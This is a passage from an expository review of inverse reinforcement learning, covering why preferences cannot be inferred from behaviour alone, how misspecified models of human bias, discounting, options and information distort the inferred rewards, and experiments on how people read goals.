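All these remedies require the observer to know how the person gets from wants to actions. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this requirement. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and confusions. The observer knows the policy π completely and looks for pairs that satisfy p(R) = π.

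Every reward function belongs to such a pair, because any R can be paired with the planner p that produces π whatever the reward function is. Armstrong and Mindermann call this one-line proof trivial, but it means that observing the person in new environments no longer helps. The policy already covers what the person would do in every situation, and all the competing pairs agree on it.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, and with the cards on the table she has a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and expect to win because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.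 Watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help a human observer tell which she wants, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such an observer is already making many assumptions about how people think.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) models behaviour as the product of a reward function, which represents what a person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. It describes three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy, or pattern of behaviour. Suppose an owner wants the room at 21 degrees but sets the thermostat to 26, mistakenly believing that the room will then heat up faster. In the first pair, the owner is fully rational and wants the thermostat set to 26. In the second, the owner wants to avoid that setting but always chooses the action that least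 serves their wants. In the third, the owner has no preferences and sets the thermostat to 26 regardless. All three fit the observed behaviour as well as the true explanation does, so the behaviour alone cannot reveal that the owner wants 21 degrees.

- The owner wants nothing. The reward function is zero everywhere, and the planner produces the owner's actions regardless.
- The owner wants exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for whichever action the policy takes and 0 for any other, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
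- The owner hates everything they do. The reward is −1 for whichever action the policy takes, and the planner always takes the worst one.

Negating both parts of the sensible explanation gives another pair. This owner wants to avoid 21 degrees but chooses the actions that serve that goal worst, so the room ends up at 21. This pair fits the behaviour equally well, but a machine that acted on it would make the room as uncomfortable as it could.

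How badly could a machine do if it couldn't tell these apart? Armstrong and Mindermann apply a bound that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. For any policy π that the machine follows,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

Here Reg is regret, which is how much worse the policy does than the best available policy under R. Suppose the machine must either heat a room or leave it cold, and each option is worth between −1 and 1 to the person. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the machine picks an option worth −1 and the other is worth 1. Choosing by coin toss reduces the worst-case expected regret to 1, and no policy can lower it further.

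This is a worst case over every conceivable reward function, including those of people who prefer the cold, so a typical machine wouldn't necessarily do this badly. In the same example, a machine given only the information that the person doesn't prefer the cold can heat the room with no regret.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Most people would reject the degenerate explanations as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that we can't rule them out by preferring the simplest theory that fits, as scientists often do with rival theories. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object.

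The argument starts with the observation that any pair that fits also generates the policy, since a program only has to apply the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Given the policy, each degenerate pair takes only a few more lines of code ("ignore the reward and do this", or "give 1 for doing this"), so the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair can be. The reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one.

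The word "about" is the weak point, because program length depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and every other pair is very long, and the argument would fail. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this. They first state two "semi-formal" results for any "reasonable" language, without defining "reasonable". They then make the results precise by calling a language reasonable if it can carry out the necessary steps with at most c extra symbols, for some c that seems intuitively small. The precise propositions follow almost directly from that definition, so the argument depends heavily on whether one accepts it. The definition is easy to accept for ordinary languages, in which a short loop can pick the largest of several numbers.

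A small c can still matter. A standard simplicity prior halves a theory's probability for each extra bit of program, so a difference of 20 bits amounts to odds of about a million to one. The prior can therefore strongly favour one of two pairs that count as equally simple by Armstrong and Mindermann's standard. This does little to help recover the sensible pair, because whether the prior favours that pair or its reverse could depend on something unrelated to the person, such as whether the language has a shorter command for "maximise" or for "minimise".

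The propositions show that the sensible explanation can at best do about as well as the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it does much worse, and they give supporting evidence but no proof. A sensible explanation has to specify each bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people really wanted must say how large the distortion was for each good. People also disagree about what counts as a distortion. In a 1974 study of a puzzle about gambles, Slovic and Tversky found that participants differed over which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

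Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help much. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the explanation that the owner wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch a proof that the degenerate pairs remain competitive when the measure counts a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude the three standard cases, but one can build other degenerate pairs that split the complexity between the two in any proportion.

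### How much has to be assumed

People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and regard finding a minimal set as the best way forward. *Normative assumptions*, an essay that continues this work, defines them as assumptions that distinguish between pairs with the same policy. One example is the assumption that people's stated regret is accurate. If the thermostat owner complains, "I shouldn't have set it to 26, the bedroom was like an oven," the complaint is evidence against a wish for 26 degrees under this assumption. Without it, the complaint is just one more action that each pair has to fit. *Normative assumptions* acknowledges that people sometimes lie or leave things out, so the assumption has exceptions.

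Requiring a short reward function and a planner that is good at achieving it excludes the owner who wants nothing and the one who hates everything they do, but it tends to pick out means instead of ends. Someone who works long hours to support a family is very effective at earning money, and "wants money" is a shorter description than anything that mentions the family.

The theorem shows that some assumptions are necessary, but they may be few and easy to find, and the heating example suggests that even a weak one can remove much of the regret. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a different reason for pessimism, which doesn't depend on programming languages. He imagines a system with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano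 calls this the "easy goal inference problem" because it removes every practical obstacle, yet he still considers it wide open.

The difficulty comes from trying to do better than the person. A perfectly accurate model of someone's behaviour only allows a machine to imitate them. To improve on them, the machine needs to know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes, so that it can leave those out. The model of human error, which Christiano calls "the main affair" rather than "an afterthought", therefore determines everything the machine does differently from the person.

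Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but better predictions can't distinguish "wants 26 degrees" from "wants 21 but misunderstands the dial" when both predict the same settings. Armstrong, in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, argues on the same grounds that a system could not learn a person's biases and wants together from behaviour alone. Christiano doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing human behaviour as a whole, and suspects that advances in cognitive science might only show that the question was badly posed.

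Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks. When people drive from one place to another, they are nearly rational, and a simple model of their errors is roughly right, which is not the case when they design a city or run a company. This distinction seems fair, though it rests on judgement and not on proof. It also explains how inverse reinforcement learning can work well on route choice even though the theorem holds. On a familiar road, the assumption that drivers mostly want to arrive soon and cheaply supplies most of the information that behaviour can't. When such an assumption is wrong, the system's model is misspecified, and the next section describes the consequences.

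### People who are still learning what they like

People who start out making poor choices and get better fall between perfect rationality and unknown irrationality. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied what an observer can infer from them. The learner tries actions and experiences the rewards, while the observer sees only the actions.

In the first model, the person is a *no-regret learner*, someone whose average shortfall per choice, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks towards zero over time. The model covers many ways of learning because it does not restrict how the person improves. An observer can identify the best action simply by assuming that the person's last choice is the one they like most. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer's total shortfall is at most 1 more than the learner's. If a viewer loses 100 units of enjoyment over 10,000 films while finding out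 what they like, the observer loses at most 101, or about 0.01 per film.

Behaviour may not reveal how strongly the person prefers that action. Suppose a viewer can choose between thrillers and comedies and watches a thriller every night. They may love thrillers and get nothing from comedies, with rewards of 1 and 0, or they may enjoy both equally, with rewards of 0.5 each. Always watching thrillers is optimal in both cases, so the viewer counts as a no-regret learner either way. No algorithm can tell the two cases apart, so however long it watches, its guess will be substantially wrong in at least one of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that no observer can guarantee an average error that shrinks to zero.

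A service that has run out of thrillers needs to know whether each viewer would accept a comedy instead, which their choice of thrillers doesn't reveal. The viewer who likes both genres would be happy with a comedy, but the other would rather go to bed. The same problem arises whenever the best option disappears or its price changes, so knowing only a person's favourite is little help in a new situation.

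An observer can learn more from people who keep making mistakes. In the second model, the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of the rewards that gradually become accurate. The observer can work out the differences between rewards by counting choices. If a viewer picks thrillers 70% of the time, comedies 20% and horror 10%, and β = 1, then the reward for thrillers is higher than for comedies by ln(70/20), or about 1.25, and the reward for comedies is higher than for horror by ln(20/10), or about 0.69. Early choices distort the counts, but their influence fades. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error goes to zero if the viewer's estimates improve fast enough.

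This result requires the observer to know β, or the scale of the preferences is lost. The guarantee is also weak for rarely chosen actions. If the least popular genre gets one choice in a thousand, the bound is about a hundred times looser than if it gets one in ten. The model also assumes an unusual kind of person, whose estimates become perfect but whose choices stay noisy in exact proportion to the differences in value. Someone who learns their favourite and sticks to it stops providing the information the method needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer could also learn to predict the Boltzmann learner's choice probabilities efficiently, but do not prove it.

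### Impatience that changes with time

The formulas so far discount future rewards by the same factor at each step. In experiments, *hyperbolic discounting* often fits people's choices better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), for some constant k, so the weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines what behaviour can reveal about people who discount this way.

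Their example is a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising −16 and the benefits of exercise 30, each coming one step after the last, with k = 1. Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it looks worthwhile. Once the person has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home looks better. Constant-factor discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals.

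The person's behaviour depends on how they handle this. A "resolute" person buys the membership and exercises as planned. A "naive" person buys it but then goes home instead of exercising. A "sophisticated" person foresees going home, so they don't buy one. All three have the same reward function. An observer who assumed ordinary discounting might conclude that the naive person likes owning gym memberships and that the sophisticated person doesn't care about fitness.

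Skalse and Abate prove that choices can leave a person's long-term interests unclear even if the observer knows exactly how the person discounts and which of these types they are. Take someone with k = 1 who keeps choosing an unfamiliar pastime over doing nothing. The pastime might be worth −1 today and 4 tomorrow, like a run, or 4 today and −6 tomorrow, like a night of heavy drinking. To this person, both are worth 1 overall, because −1 + 4/2 = 1 and 4 − 6/2 = 1, so they would make the same choices in either case. With a more patient discount factor of 0.9, the run is worth 2.6 and the drinking −1.4. A machine trying to serve the person's long-term interests would have to distinguish the two, and it couldn't do so from the choices.

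Letting the person commit a day in advance would separate these two cases, since the run would then be worth about 0.83 and the drinking 0. But the theorem also applies to the new arrangement. In almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under ordinary discounting. The only exception is when the ordinary discount factor matches the person's discounting over the first step.

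If the machine adopted the person's impatience, the ambiguity would do no harm in the environment where it had observed them, because it would recommend the pastime either way. The ambiguity matters when the machine treats impatience as a mistake to correct. Deciding whether impatience is a mistake or part of what the person wants again requires a normative assumption.

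## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

No behavioural model describes a person exactly, so any system that infers goals has to work with a somewhat inaccurate one. Some errors do no harm. A wrong β, for example, doesn't change the estimate that a minute is worth 69 cents to the toll-road driver. Other errors shift the answer a little. If the driver believes that the first toll road saves 15 minutes when it saves 10, the same choices mean that a minute is worth 58 cents to the driver, but an observer who assumes accurate beliefs will still infer 69. Published proofs seem to conflict on whether errors always stay this small.

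### Which mistakes each model tolerates

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write f for the behavioural model that the system assumes and g for the way the person really acts. Each turns a reward function into a policy. The person's true reward function R* produces the policy g(R*). With unlimited data, the system settles on a reward function R_H that would produce the same policy under its own assumption:

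f(R_H) = g(R*)

The assumed model is *robust* to the mistake if R_H is equivalent to R*, whatever R* is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires both functions to have the same best policies, which is enough for a machine that can find the best policy. The stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the machine can't find the best policy. Robustness also requires that the assumed model produce a function equivalent to R* when the model is correct, and that the person never do anything that is impossible under the model.

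The assumption that people act optimally isn't robust to any mistake, even by the weaker standard. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality still identifies the best policy as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best one most often. For the full ranking to be right as well, the only mistake can be in the value of β.

Suppose an owner likes 20 degrees best, 22 second best and 18 least. On 70% of evenings they choose 20, and on the others they pick one of the three settings at random, so they choose 20 on 80% of evenings and 18 and 22 on 10% each. With β = 1, the system correctly infers that 20 is best, by ln 8, or about 2.1. But it also infers that 18 and 22 are equally good, so if 20 became unavailable, it would have no reason to choose 22 over 18.

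Systematic mistakes violate the condition that the person takes the best action most often. If the owner wants 21 degrees but sets the thermostat to 26, the system infers that 26 is best.

The causal entropy model still ranks all policies correctly if its only error is the weight it gives to randomness. Skalse and Abate place its tolerance for error between that of the other two models, but they found no intuitive description of the other errors that still let it identify the best policies.

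### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor, even by the weaker standard. Suppose switching the heating on costs an owner 1 now and gives warmth worth 2 an hour later. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, switching it on is worth −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8 more than leaving it off. The owner's choices reveal this total but not the separate values of the cost and the warmth.

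If the system assumes a factor of 0.95, any cost c and warmth b for which −c + 0.95b = 0.8 will fit. A cost of 1.1 and a warmth of 2 fit and are nearly right, but a cost of 94.2 and a warmth of 100 fit equally well. With the second pair, the system still switches the heating on as long as it keeps the wrong factor, because the errors in the factor and the values cancel. If an engineer corrects the factor to 0.9, the total becomes −94.2 + 90 = −4.2, and the system leaves the heating off, so the owner is cold.

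A system that had used 0.9 from the start might also have settled on extreme numbers, such as a cost of 89.2 and a warmth of 100, but the total would still have been 0.8 and the decision would have been right. The ambiguity about cost and warmth is harmful only when the factor is wrong.

A system's wrong beliefs about the environment have the same effect. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a slippery floor, where a person who tries to step right lands straight to the right or on one of the two diagonals, each with probability 1/3. The average reward is 1 if every outcome is worth 1, and also if the straight step is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth 2, so a person will behave the same way with either reward function. A system that thinks the floor is dry will infer that the person likes stepping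 straight to the right, but a person with the second reward function dislikes it.

The discount factor is the more worrying of the two because researchers tend to choose it somewhat arbitrarily and published estimates of how people discount vary widely. The 2023 theorem did not show how much a small error matters, because it counted any difference in the ranking of policies as a failure. In the 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 (the same ranking) to 1 (the opposite ranking), with unrelated reward functions about 0.5 apart. Worst-case regret is low if and only if this distance is small. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities, however small, leaves the system with no guarantee of a distance below 0.5.

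Small errors in the observed behaviour also remove the guarantee. With β = 1, someone who prefers 22 degrees to 20 by 0.01 chooses it 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time, so a tiny error in the observed behaviour can make the system confuse the two. Ruling out very small reward functions doesn't help, because shaping can make a reward function as large as one likes without changing the behaviour.

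These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions voids the guarantee even if the system would do well with nearly all the others. In the heating example, a little background knowledge prevents the failure. If the engineer knows that the cost lies between 0 and 2, the warmth must lie between 0.84 and 2.95. Correcting the discount factor then gives a total between 0.65 and 0.76, so the heating still comes on. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of their negative results, but the true reward function has to be among those that remain.

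### A more hopeful proof

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also begin with a negative result. They measure the error in the model by its *KL divergence* from the person's real policy. This is the average, over the person's actions, of the logarithm of each action's real probability divided by the probability the model gives it. If a person chooses each of two options 50% of the time and the model predicts 57% for one of them, the divergence is about 0.01. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters, the numbers that define the reward function.

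Hong and colleagues prove that when actions are continuous, like the position of a dial, an arbitrarily small divergence between the model and the person's behaviour can produce a reward error of more than half the largest possible value. The proof constructs a person who behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that for one reward function they greatly favour a tiny interval around each action in the record. In the paper's example, the system observes a single action at the top of the dial and infers that the person likes high settings. The person actually likes low settings, but overrates a tiny interval around that action by a factor of a billion. The interval is so narrow that the person's policy and the model's are almost identical overall. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, since the bias has to occur exactly where the data are.

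Their main theorem excludes such cases by assuming that policies are *strongly log-concave*. This means that as a reward parameter increases, the logarithm of each action's probability follows a curve that bends downwards by at least some amount c everywhere. An action that has begun to lose its appeal then never regains it. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

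A better model of the person therefore lowers the upper limit on the error in the inferred reward. The limit applies to the squared error, so reducing the model's divergence to a quarter halves the maximum error.

How tight this bound is depends on c. For a Boltzmann-rational choice between two options, with their difference in value as the parameter, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing one of them. At 50% that is 0.25. If the person might choose one option 99% of the time, c is at most about 0.01, and 2/c is at least 200. The bound then allows a squared error of 2, or an error of about 1.4 units of value, even when the divergence is only 0.01.

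The paper also bounds the divergence caused by a wrong discount factor. For two actions, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the bound is 40, which is too loose to be useful. Log-concavity can also fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The heating example shows why the two sets of theorems don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward function fits the data best. If the engineer already knows that the warmth is worth 2, only the cost is unknown, and assuming 0.95 instead of 0.9 changes the estimated cost from 1 to 1.1, so a small mistake in the model produces a small mistake in the reward. If both numbers are unknown, as Skalse and Abate allow, the same mistake permits an answer in which the cost is 94.2 and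 the warmth is worth 100.

The theorems also use different definitions of a small error. Parameters of 0.01 and −0.01 for preferring a warmer room are close in value, but they rank a warmer and a cooler setting in opposite orders. Doubling every reward changes the parameters substantially without changing any decision. Skalse and Abate criticise the squared distance between parameters for this reason, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that better measures exist. The optimistic theorem is most useful for narrow tasks in which the designers know nearly everything about what the person wants. The pessimistic ones apply when a system has to learn what someone values from little information, which is closer to what most people mean by learning human intentions.

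Hong and colleagues tested their theorem on simulated people. In one task, a person crosses a grid on which 30% of moves go astray. The grid has a goal worth 3, an easier waypoint worth 1, and lava that traps anyone who steps in it. The system is given all of this except the goal's value, which it estimates within a range of 1 to 4. Some simulated people underestimated how often moves go astray, so they headed for the goal when the waypoint was the safer choice. Others were short-sighted and stopped at the waypoint. On all three maps, the error in the goal's value grew more slowly than the divergence, and small divergences didn't produce large errors.

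The second task was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player sets down a spacecraft. The system had to infer the position of the landing pad from simulated pilots who either misjudged their engines or hadn't finished learning to fly. The pattern was the same, and it appeared again with a policy copied from ten human players. But in both tasks the system had to find only one number, and the true value was within the range it searched. The tests therefore leave out the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's results.

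### Building the bias into the model

The obvious remedy for errors caused by a wrong model is a better model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could quit. A model that treats departures from the best action as random noise can predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what this person values.

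Their alternative includes two systematic errors, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. It considers many possible people, each with their own tastes, beliefs, discount rate, amount of noise and degree of foresight, and uses Bayes' rule to work out how probable each is given the observed actions. In one example, people look for lunch on a small map. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Assuming her choices aren't just very noisy, the model infers that she prefers the café, but not by enough to resist a doughnut at close range. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, which suggests that she foresees the temptation. If a noodle shop on her route is closed, she may instead have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

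In another test, the person went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café, which is only slightly above even odds and seems right for three lunches. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and had to treat the café visit as noise. The example shows that the most frequent choice needn't be the preferred one, but Evans and colleagues constructed the three episodes by hand, so it provides no error rate.

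Including the wrong bias in a model of a person can be worse than including none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline. A system that attributes this behaviour to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. If it acted on that conclusion, it might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

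Shah and colleagues tried to avoid choosing a bias by having a neural network learn how the person plans. They simulated five people moving around a grid of good and bad squares. Two discounted hyperbolically, one with foresight and one without. One was overconfident that moves would go as intended, one was underconfident, and one could only plan a few steps ahead. The network took a map and a reward function and predicted the person's policy. After training it, the researchers could infer a reward function by adjusting it until the predicted policy matched the observed one.

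Such a network can't distinguish someone who pursues a goal from someone who tries to avoid it, so it needs extra information. In one version, Shah and colleagues gave it some tasks with known rewards so that it could learn how the person plans. In the other, they assumed the person was close to optimal and pushed the network towards optimal planning. Both versions also assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

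Learning the bias led to better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this harmed the inferences far more than learning the bias helped them. An exact model with a slightly wrong bias did better even when the network had known rewards to learn from. The result reflects the planning networks of 2019, and Shah and colleagues expected the method to improve as networks did, though a more accurate network would still need the extra information.

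### Mistakes that help

A bias can make a person's preferences easier to infer if the system knows about the bias. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human Irrationality*, describe two rewards of different sizes that lie near a hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about which one they prefer. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. In all three of the paper's simulated environments, some irrational people revealed more about their rewards than a rational person did, because their actions varied more with what they wanted.

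The advantage depends on having the correct model of the person. A system that assumes the optimist is rational will conclude that the reward is worth a serious risk of falling into the hole, and so will overestimate the reward's value.

Uncertainty can help in a similar way. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and proves that how they weigh one kind of mistake against another is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. Nearly any doctor would treat patients with a 99% chance of having a disease and not those with a 1% chance, so an observer learns little from those decisions. But if a doctor treats patients with a 30% chance and not those with a 20% chance, an observer can infer that the doctor considers a missed case between 2.3 and 4 times as bad as an unnecessary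 treatment.

### Options the person never had

A system can understand someone's biases and still be wrong about their situation. Steinhardt and Evans made this point in a 2017 essay, *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of their worries was records that cover each person only briefly. A student who spends a month on tedious exercises will seem to enjoy them if the record stops before the exam.

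*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a system is wrong about which options a person had. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. The purchase is not evidence of which pack they prefer. If the system assumes the shopper compared the two, each further purchase strengthens its false belief that they prefer the expensive one, as each evening with a guest strengthened the false belief in the thermostat example.

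Freedman and colleagues simulated people who had to cross four grids containing lava. Each person chose the best route from a limited list, and the system inferred the penalties for lava and for time from that choice, using a mistaken list of the person's options. Reaching the goal was worth 2. The regret in the table is how much worse this system did than one that knew the person's real options, so it is negative when the mistake helped. There were 24 trials of each kind.

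| Did the person have the best route? | The system's list, compared with the person's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves some routes out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some routes | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No | Adds some routes | 0.228 |
| No | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so the mistake usually made no difference to what the system did. The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst was 24.7, more than twelve times the value of the goal.

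In one such case, the person had only two routes, both long and full of lava, and took the slightly better one. The system's list of possible routes included that one and several shorter ones with less lava, but not the worse route the person had rejected. The chosen route was therefore the worst on the list, so the system inferred that the person wanted a long trip through as much lava as possible. This can't happen if the person had a real choice and the list includes everything they could have done, because it will then include something worse that they rejected.

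The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the lists turns every loss into an equal gain when the person would choose the same route from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that, in this case, the average regret is zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

They suggest that designers should assume too many options rather than too few. This would make disasters less likely, but it wouldn't help the peanut shopper, because in that case the system already assumes one option too many. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the end of the task. One available route avoided the lava altogether but didn't end at the goal. The system assumed that the person had considered and rejected this route, and the regret was 0.67.

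### Information the person had and the system didn't

The record can also omit something that the person saw. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't record blood pressure, so similar patients appear to receive different treatments. Standard IRL infers that B is better and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, the inferred reward for B is higher than that for A by ln 3, or about 1.1. A machine that acted on this would give B to the patients who need A.

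Benac and colleagues assume the opposite, that the experts were nearly optimal, and ask how much information must be missing for this to be true. Their method first fits one reward function to the whole record and keeps it fixed. It then finds the smallest adjustments to the rewards in each episode that make the recorded actions look optimal. The size of these adjustments indicates how much information may be missing.

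They tested this on simulated travellers who turned left or right depending on something the system couldn't see. At the turning points, standard IRL predicted 67.9% of actions correctly, and the adjustments raised this to 99.6%. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined one turn, 1.1 when one fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined two turns. The size of the adjustments therefore followed the amount of hidden information rather than the number of decisions. In a cancer treatment simulator, the adjustments grew from 0.54 to 1.65 as the researchers hid more of the patient's condition.

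They also applied the method to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Standard IRL matched 63% of the clinicians' decisions when given the time and all 14 clinical measurements, and 55% when given only the time. The adjustments raised both figures to about 90%. They were less than half as large when the measurements were available (5.6 against 13.7). Adding only measurements that predict little left the adjustments almost unchanged, at 13.6.

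The higher accuracy isn't evidence that the clinicians were right, because adjustments fitted to each episode could in principle reproduce any sequence of decisions, including bad ones. This method attributes clinicians' errors to information the model lacks, while standard IRL counts decisions based on such information as errors. The intensive-care record doesn't show which interpretation is correct, just as the toll-road driver's record didn't show why the driver took the free road on some days. The tests also measured how well the method predicted actions, not whether it recovered the right reward function.

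### Planted biases and real people

In a simulation, the researcher chooses both the simulated person's bias and the list of biases that the system can infer. Evans and colleagues' model can detect temptation and false beliefs because they included both. If a person's real difficulty is something else, such as the student's underestimate of the work, the model will attribute it to one of the biases on its list, to noise or to a preference.

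Researchers can also plant only some of the biases that people have. Shah and colleagues discuss people's tendency to overrate events that are recent or easy to recall, but they found that these effects depend too much on context to carry over to a grid in any obvious way, so they used simple overconfidence and underconfidence instead. Their method assumes that people have the same biases across similar tasks, though they doubt that this is true of every task. Freedman and colleagues drew most of their lists of routes at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Their experiment shows that a wrong list can lead a system to infer the opposite of what someone wants, but how often this happens in the table depends on how they drew the lists.

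A simulated person also has a definite reward function, such as a value of 3 for the goal on the grid. A real person choosing between a warm room and a lower heating bill may have no fixed trade-off between the two, and may choose differently depending on which they thought about first. In that case, there is no true value to measure the system's error against.

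## Experiments with human participants

People constantly infer one another's goals, usually from very little evidence. To find out how they do it, psychologists show participants a short animation, ask what the figure in it wants, and compare their answers with the inferences of a Bayesian model.

### How people read one another

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed 16 participants an animation of a hungry student on a campus with parking spaces for two food trucks. The student leaves an office and can see a Korean truck, but walks past it to look round the corner of a building. The student finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. On average, participants judged that the student liked Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck round the corner, although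 none appears in the animation.

The model reaches the same conclusion using a version of Bayesian IRL. It assumes that the student notices whatever is in their line of sight, updates their beliefs, dislikes walking and chooses by the Boltzmann formula. It then weights many combinations of tastes and initial beliefs by how well each predicts the walk. Baker and colleagues compared this model with three simpler ones on 73 scenarios. The table gives the correlation between each model's answers and the participants' average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

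| Model | What the student wants | What the student believed |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The movement model doesn't represent goals or beliefs, yet it matched the full model on beliefs, helped by five weights fitted to the participants' own answers about beliefs. In a second experiment, participants couldn't see three food carts and had to infer the carts' locations from how someone searched for lunch. The movement model did much worse there, reaching 0.61 compared with the full model's 0.91.

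The 0.91 for wants in the first experiment is less impressive than it looks because it mainly reflects how well the model distinguished seven types of scenario, such as "goes straight to the near truck". Within each type, its predictions had almost no relation to the ratings, which hardly varied.

Earlier experiments with simpler mazes had a similar weakness. Sixteen people watched a dot move round a wall and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three letters. A Bayesian model in which the dot's goal could change correlated with their ratings at 0.97, but a rule based only on the latest move reached 0.96. The difference appeared mainly when the latest move was ambiguous. If the dot had gone round the wall and passed a gap that led straight to B, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule gave them about equal ratings.

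These correlations measure how closely the model's inferences match participants' judgements, not whether either is accurate. The student in the animation is a triangle following a path the researchers laid out, so it has no real food preference to check the inferences against. If a real student walked round the corner to look for a friend, the model and the participants would both wrongly infer that the student wanted Mexican food. Baker and colleagues also excluded five of their original 78 scenarios because the paths made no sense for a rational person, so the results provide little evidence about how people interpret mistakes.

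The experiments are more useful as evidence about the assumptions people make when they infer what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. The results suggest that two of these are that others avoid unnecessary effort and that they act on what they have seen. When Baker and colleagues removed either assumption from the model, it could no longer predict what participants thought the student believed.

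### Correcting a robot by hand

Researchers can test a machine that infers goals by giving a person a goal and checking whether the machine infers it correctly. Several studies have done this with a robot arm that carries a cup.

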